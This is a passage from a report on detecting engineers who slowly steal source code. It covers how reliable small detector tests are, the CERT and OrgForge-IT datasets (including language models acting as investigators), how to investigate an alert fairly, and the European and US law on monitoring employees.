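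The detector will probably do poorly on test campaigns inside an engineer's own area, but those results show how much the company has to rely on other defenses for that code.

A replay can't reveal gaps in the logging, because the company writes the simulated reads straight into the log. A few volunteers should also read an agreed set of files on the live systems, using the code search tool, a clone and a coding agent. The company can then check which of those reads appear in the log under the volunteers' names.

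### How little a small test proves

In Google's exercise, Facade found three or four of fifteen volunteer attackers. Four of fifteen is 27%, but another fifteen attackers might have given a quite different result. If a test finds a share *p* of *n* thefts, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (the range of true recall reasonably consistent with the result) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

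If the detector catches four of fifteen insiders, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 52%.

A test in which the detector catches no simulated thefts also doesn't show that its recall is zero. If true recall were 15%, the chance of missing all of twenty thefts would be 0.85^20, or about 4%, so a recall of up to about 15% remains plausible after such a result. Dividing three by the number of simulated thefts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

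To measure a recall of 80% to within about 10 percentage points either way, a company needs around 60 campaigns. The test above has six kinds of campaign (three lengths, each inside and outside the person's area), so it needs about 360 in total. Replaying logs makes that practical. The targets have to vary as well as the engineers, because 60 campaigns against the same pricing engine would mostly measure how easy it is to detect access to that engine.

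### The CERT dataset

Most researchers can't get a company's real logs, so many use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates logins, emails, web visits, file use and portable drives at an invented organization. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* (2013) describes how they generated this kind of data for a US defense research program. Their software gives each simulated employee relationships, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, which influence behavior. In one scenario, an employee becomes angry after layoffs, becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox.

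Anyone can use synthetic data without invading a real employee's privacy, and researchers know exactly which simulated employees are malicious. But Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data to copy, so they chose most of the settings themselves. Their synthetic data was far more consistent and "clean" than the real data the program later used. They warn that a good result on synthetic data shows at best that a system detects threats that fit the data makers' ideas of normal and malicious behavior.

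Kantchelian and colleagues object that the simulated innocent users are too predictable, which can make false positive rates look lower than they would be in a large company. If every simulated engineer read between 500 and 700 files a month, someone who read 1,200 would stand out. Real engineers' reading varies far more from month to month. The objection seems right, and it applies especially to tests of slow theft, which a detector has to distinguish from this kind of variation.

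The dataset's high base rates are a separate problem because they raise a detector's precision. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports 70 malicious employees out of 1,000 in one version of the dataset and 99 out of 2,000 in another. In the first, a detector with 80% recall and a 2.5% false positive rate would flag 56 insiders and about 23 innocent people, for a precision of 71%. The same detector would have a precision of 1.6% if one engineer in 2,000 were stealing.

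Another version avoids this with only five malicious users, but *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) cautions that five people can't support broad claims. By the formula above, a detector that found all five could still have a true recall of 57%.

High scores on CERT data are therefore weak evidence that a detector works. *OrgForge-IT* cites an accuracy of 96.61% for the model in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), but where one engineer in 2,000 is a thief, a detector that never flags anyone is 99.95% accurate. *OrgForge-IT* also compares F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports that existing methods average 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on newer simulated data from *Chimera* (2025), in which AI agents act as employees.

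### Language models as investigators

*OrgForge-IT* tests whether language models can find insiders in simulated company records. Ordinary software determines what happens in the company, and language models write only the text of messages and emails, so the records can't contradict each other about the facts. The simulation covers 51 days and contains 2,904 records, of which 106 belong to the three insiders.

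The models first search seven-day windows for suspicious employees, and need two signals to pass an employee to the next stage. They then review that employee's whole timeline and give a verdict. All ten models correctly identified a disgruntled employee and a malicious one. Eight also wrongly implicated Chris, whose account the malicious employee had accessed after a deceptive phone call. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 inferred from Chris's usual devices that someone else had used the account.

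The false positive rates differed much more. On records from before the insider activity began, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 (81.3%). It investigated almost everyone before reaching the same final verdicts as seven other models.

The third insider, Jordan, accidentally put a password or similar secret into a proposed code change. This produces only one signal, so the two-signal rule would always miss it. The benchmark handles such cases with a separate scan.

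These results provide little evidence about slow theft of code. The simulation was designed to have the malicious employee clone repositories abnormally often and the disgruntled one regularly read other departments' tickets, but no model correctly cited either behavior as evidence. Behaviors occur partly at random in the simulation, so there may have been few such records to cite. The models relied on other signs, such as odd working hours and emails to personal accounts. An insider who worked normal hours and only read code would leave them much less evidence.

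The samples are also tiny. Finding both of two insiders is consistent with a true recall of 34%, and one false positive among 48 people is consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. For 2,000 engineers, that is between about 7 and 220 false alerts. Newer models may do better than those tested in March 2026, but showing this would require a larger simulation.

### The missing test on real repository logs

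No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to use real logs of engineers reading repositories. Google's test of Facade did not cover repository files. The closest match is still the 2014 work by Gates and colleagues, which did not include slow theft.

*Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) searches real repositories for commits that add or remove unusual amounts of information. An insider who only reads code makes no commits, so this method would not detect them.

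*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) presents a detector for commits forged in another developer's name. When 10% of the commits in a test had swapped authors, one version of the detector found 63% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. In an incident with only two forged commits, one way of ranking the commits put 2,305 innocent ones ahead of the second forgery, and another put 11,700 ahead of the first. Two forgeries are too few to establish a general rate, but the contrast suggests that a detector tested only on data with many thieves may perform much worse when thieves are rare.

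## Investigating an alert and respecting the limits on monitoring engineers

Suppose a detector flags an engineer on the payments team who has read 840 of the pricing engine's 1,200 files (70%) over eight months. The investigator can't tell from the alert whether she is gradually collecting the code to steal it or is about to join the pricing team. In the earlier example, about ten in eleven alerts were false with a budget of five alerts a month, so an innocent explanation is more likely.

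The investigator should start with the checks that intrude least on the engineer. Looking for log errors doesn't require her name, whereas searching her laptop or interviewing her can damage her standing even if she has done nothing wrong. But if there are signs that code is leaving the company now, the company should suspend her access first and do the checks afterward.

### From the log to the conversation

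The log may misclassify what she read. If the pricing team took over 500 files from payments in March, her earlier routine work on those files may now count as reading the pricing engine. The timing of the reads can also show whether software opened the files. A person could open 840 files over 160 working days, but not 600 of them within two minutes. If software opened them, the investigator has to find out who started the program and where its output went, because it could be a coding agent searching the code or a script copying it.

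The analyst next checks whether her job has changed. Personnel records show transfers, and the on-call schedule and incident reports show whether she helped with a pricing failure. Kantchelian and colleagues describe analysts looking at a person's role, team and projects, and any history of collaboration with the team that owns the file. If she has applied for a job on the pricing team, the personnel department can confirm that a move is pending but not yet official.

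The investigator can then match her reads with bug reports and code reviews. Suppose nine bug reports and four reviews plausibly account for 210 of the 840 files. The other 630, more than half of the pricing engine, are still unexplained. The investigator should therefore not stop checking after finding one relevant bug report.

If much of the reading remains unexplained, investigators next check where the copies are. Files in an ordinary working copy on her company laptop mean little, but a separate folder that contains only pricing files, or a copy on a machine she doesn't use for work, needs an explanation.

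After that, the investigator looks for transfers out of the company, such as uploads, emails and files copied to portable drives. The search should go back further than the eight months in the alert, as the Linwei Ding case showed. Microsoft Purview can link up to four kinds of action into a sequence: collecting files, moving them out, disguising them (for example, by renaming them) and deleting them. A sequence is stronger evidence than any single step, because engineers often rename and delete files.

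Someone should talk to her only after that, starting with an open question about her work on pricing. Asking earlier could let an innocent engineer clear up the matter in five minutes and avoid a secret search of her records, but it would also alert a thief, who could then destroy evidence. An investigator can get some of the benefit of asking early by first asking the pricing team which people from payments have been working with them.

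The company should search its records before interviewing the engineer, because Google relied on Ding's word when it closed its first inquiry. It should also keep anyone who could be a suspect out of the investigation, so that nobody else is blamed, as Peter Williams's subordinate was. Gardner and colleagues recommend that management, human resources, lawyers, security staff and the owners of the data all take part in managing insider risk. A few of them are enough to handle a single alert until there is a decision to make.

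### How much each check should change the investigator's mind

The checks can be treated as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of theft. Suppose investigators find a good work reason for 70% of innocent engineers who trigger an alert and for 20% of thieves, who also have real jobs. Suppose too that 60% of thieves keep copies in an unusual place, compared with 5% of the innocent engineers. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two checks are independent.)

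| What the investigator has found | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| The alert alone | 9% |
| No work reason | 21% |
| No work reason, and copies in an unusual place | 76% |
| No work reason, but no unusual copies | 10% |

An engineer who read code for no recorded reason is still probably innocent, because people often read code without opening a ticket. Searching for copies is much more informative in this example, but even a 76% probability of guilt leaves about a one in four chance of accusing an innocent person.

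### Curiosity, a new role or theft

The same 840 files could come from any of three engineers. The table gives typical evidence for each, though real cases will overlap.

| Evidence | Curiosity | Preparing for a new role | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she read | Scattered files, often design notes and well-known parts | Files that the new job would involve | Most of what a working copy needs, including dull supporting files |
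| Who knew about it | Often colleagues she asked about the code | A manager or the pricing team | Usually nobody at the company |
| What she did with it | Asked questions or suggested a fix | Took on small tasks or reviews | Kept copies that her work does not explain |
| What left the company | Nothing | Nothing | Files, sometimes followed by renaming or deletion |

The last row separates the explanations best, but its records are the most likely to have gaps. An insider who has not yet moved anything out looks the same in that row as a curious colleague.

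A case should close when the investigator can reproduce a log error, or when a task explains an agent's reads and the agent's output stayed where it belonged. It should also close when someone other than the engineer confirms a project or role that accounts for most of the reading, and the searches find no unexplained copies or transfers. The engineer's denial isn't enough to close a case, and neither is finding nothing suspicious in upload records that cover only the past month.

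In some cases, the investigator will find nothing wrong but still have no explanation. It would be unfair to leave an engineer under suspicion indefinitely because she once read a lot of code. The company can close the case, note which records it checked and for what period, and ask the owners of the pricing engine whether payments engineers need access to the remaining 30%. If the engineers don't need it, removing the whole team's access protects the code without singling her out.

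### Why an unusual score is not evidence of intent

A detector calculates its score from who read what and when. If a thief and an engineer preparing for a transfer leave identical logs, and their colleagues and histories are also the same, they get the same score. A high score can raise the estimated probability of theft, as in the calculation above, but only because thieves trigger alerts more often than innocent people do. It doesn't show why a particular person opened a file.

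Intent is hard to prove even with much better evidence, as the reversal of Ding's espionage convictions showed. An investigator's report should therefore describe the reads, copies and transfers, and leave out phrases such as "malicious score".

An engineer who secretly collects code can also have a lawful purpose, such as gathering evidence that the pricing engine illegally overcharges customers. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An investigator who finds signs of this should pass the case to the company's lawyers before doing anything else.

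### What mistakes cost engineers

At a false positive rate of 0.25% a month, about 14% of innocent engineers would be flagged at least once in five years if alerts were random. Most would never know, provided the early checks stayed confidential. The harm is much greater when a manager hears that someone is "under investigation" and quietly passes that person over for promotion.

Some groups may also get more than their share of alerts. Facade describes people by their meetings and code reviews, so its comparisons may work less well for part-time staff, people returning from leave and those with unusual jobs. Investigators can be biased too. Several of the best-known US prosecutions involve Chinese nationals, and an investigator who has mainly read about those cases may look harder at colleagues with Chinese names. The detector should not use nationality, and investigators should follow the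 same order of checks for everyone.

Unequal flagging is hard to measure from alerts alone. Suppose a group makes up 10% of engineers, and the company investigates 60 people a year. If flagging were equal, six of them would come from the group on average, but there would be nine or more about 14% of the time by chance. A company could easily overlook a 50% excess for years. Comparing the scores of all 2,000 engineers, including those who never triggered an alert, would reveal a difference sooner.

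Research on workplace monitoring suggests that its average effects on employees are small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, 0.09 with counterproductive behavior and almost none with performance. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. Much of this research concerns software that measures employees' performance, so the effects of access logs could be smaller. However, average effects are a poor guide to the effect on someone who is wrongly accused.

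The effect on reading may matter more for a software company. If engineers worry that opening another team's code looks suspicious, some will guess how it works or wait for someone to explain it. If each of 2,000 engineers skipped one useful look at another team's code a month and lost an hour as a result, the company would lose 2,000 hours a month, or the work of about 12 full-time engineers. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for source code. The company could also easily mistake the loss for success, because false alerts would fall as innocent engineers stopped reading outside their own area.

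A company also has a security reason to care about these harms. Gardner and colleagues report a negative correlation between insider misbehavior and how well employees feel their organization supports them. This doesn't prove that better treatment prevents theft, but careless accusations are unlikely to help prevent it.

### Safeguards at Google and Microsoft

Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade covers only potentially sensitive activity on corporate systems, and excludes personal accounts and general browsing. It describes people using information already visible inside the company, so it ignores private and hidden meetings. Google also checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented in the final results. It explains the method to its staff but keeps the model's weights and the data about individuals private.

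These are sensible limits, though the paper gives no figures for the bias check and does not name the categories. Ignoring private meetings could also make someone on a confidential project look more suspicious, because they may have few visible links to the people whose documents they open. An investigator can correct this later by asking the project's leader.

Purview replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, limits what each investigator can see based on their role, and keeps audit logs. According to Microsoft, a privacy setting lets a company choose whether alerts and cases show real or anonymized usernames. A pseudonym should reduce snap judgments during the first checks, but it won't hide much from a colleague who knows that only one person in payments has been asking about pricing. Matching reads with tickets usually requires the real name. It would be reasonable to reveal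 it only after the investigator has ruled out log errors and a second person has approved.

Purview also reports what share of reviewed alerts analysts confirmed over the past year. If a company's analysts confirmed 2 of 60 alerts, its investigators and managers should know that before they open the next case.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to access logs that identify an engineer, including logs with pseudonyms that the company can reverse. Article 6 requires a legal basis for processing these logs. Employers usually rely on their legitimate interests, so the monitoring must be necessary and the engineer's interests must not outweigh the employer's. If limiting access to the pricing engine to 30 people would protect it equally well, profiling 2,000 people is harder to justify. Consent is rarely a good basis, because few employees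 feel free to refuse.

Several other articles affect how a company runs a detector:

- Article 5 limits data to what the purpose requires and forbids keeping it longer than necessary. A company that wants years of history has to justify that, which is easier for a table of first and latest reads than for every raw event.
- Article 13 requires the company to tell engineers what it collects, why, and for how long. It doesn't have to reveal the alert threshold.
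- Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone, so a score should not suspend or dismiss anyone by itself.
- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk. Systematic monitoring of employees will normally need one.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has also stressed the importance of telling employees about monitoring in advance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read a sales engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The court ruled in his favor, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew the extent of the monitoring beforehand.

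### Works councils in Germany

Where German employees have elected a works council, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a say in introducing and using technical systems designed to monitor behavior or performance. German courts read "designed" as including any system capable of such monitoring, so the rule covers a detector even if the company calls it a security tool. If the council and the company can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

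In practice, they would negotiate a written agreement on which logs the detector uses, who can see names and what happens after an alert. The negotiation can delay the detector by months, but the agreement gives engineers a reason to believe that their scores won't appear in their performance reviews.

German law also distinguishes routine checks from covert investigation of one person. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court barred an employer from using evidence from software that had recorded a web developer's every keystroke, because the employer had no concrete suspicion beforehand. An unusual reading score alone might not count as concrete suspicion, which is another reason to complete the less intrusive checks first.

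### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats some workplace systems as high-risk, including those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. Whether this covers a detector of code theft depends mainly on how the employer uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behavior, but they exclude systems that employers use solely to protect property and company assets.

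On that reading, a detector that only protects code would fall outside this part of the high-risk class unless managers also used its scores in performance reviews. Dismissals are less clear, because the draft treats a system as making a decision if the person who formally decides relies significantly on its output. An employer who dismissed people largely because of their scores could therefore lose the exclusion. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, an online guide to the Act, don't include a security tool. Until the Commission settles the question, a company would be wise to record that the scores are used only to protect code and to stop other departments from seeing them.

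A detector inside the class would be unlikely to get an exemption. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, the Act exempts some lower-risk systems but not those that profile people, including monitoring tools that rely on behavioral scoring.

Under the amending regulation of July 2026, the EU's high-risk rules for workplace systems do not apply until December 2, 2027. A private company's system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. Companies often retrain and adjust detectors, so they may have to decide which changes count as significant.

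To test whether its detector flags an ethnic or religious group too often, a company needs data about that group, which the GDPR restricts. The same amendments extend the legal basis for some processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The provisional deal allowed such processing only where strictly necessary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

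*Recital 92* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps existing duties to inform and consult workers in force. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the Act is too close to product safety law to deal with the unequal power of employers and workers. That criticism seems fair for a detector that monitors code access, since the GDPR and works councils currently protect engineers more than the Act does. Such protection matters well beyond security teams, because Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used automated tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

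### The main rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on monitoring employees. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, with exceptions that include consent. A company is unlikely to break this law by recording which files its own server sends to an engineer, but reading her private messages during an investigation is riskier. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organize, so a company must not use a detector to watch people discussing pay or a union.

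New York, Connecticut and Delaware also require employers to give notice of monitoring. In New York, employers who monitor email, internet use or similar activity must notify new employees in writing and obtain an acknowledgment.

California goes further, with a consumer privacy law that covers employees of larger businesses and gives them the right to learn what data their employer holds. Regulations in force since January 2026 require risk assessments for some automated processing that infers an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation. From January 2027, additional rules apply to businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as dismissals, without meaningful human involvement.

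A company with engineers in several countries could run a different detector in each, but baselines work better when they include all of a person's colleagues. It may be simpler to follow the strictest rules on notice and purpose everywhere.

### Everyone lightly, or a few people closely

Companies disagree about how many people a detector should cover. In Purview, a company can apply a policy to all users or to selected groups, and it can mark "priority" users for closer inspection because of their position, access or risk history.

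One argument for monitoring all engineers is that nobody knows in advance who will steal code. Peer comparison also needs data on ordinary colleagues, and a rule that applies to everyone doesn't stigmatize a few. But most engineers never touch the code a competitor would want most, so it is hard to argue that recording and scoring everything they read is necessary.

Narrow coverage also makes better use of the alert budget. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 engineers can open the most valuable code. Five false alerts a month is a false positive rate of 2.5% among 200 people, compared with 0.25% among 2,000. In the earlier example, allowing the higher rate raises recall from 50% to 80%. The narrow detector misses every theft by the other 1,800 engineers, so it catches more thefts only if the 200 commit more than 62.5% of them (0.5 / 0.8). A company could weight thefts by value instead of counting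 them, which would probably favor the narrow detector.

That calculation doesn't help if all 2,000 engineers can open the pricing engine, because then "those with access" means everybody. The company can instead limit monitoring by code rather than by person, recording and scoring only reads of a few valuable subsystems. An engineer from any team who read 70% of the pricing engine could still trigger an alert, while someone exploring the company's test tools would not. The detector would have less data on each person's ordinary work, so investigators would have to rely more on tickets and team records. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for most companies, provided they regularly review the list of valuable subsystems.
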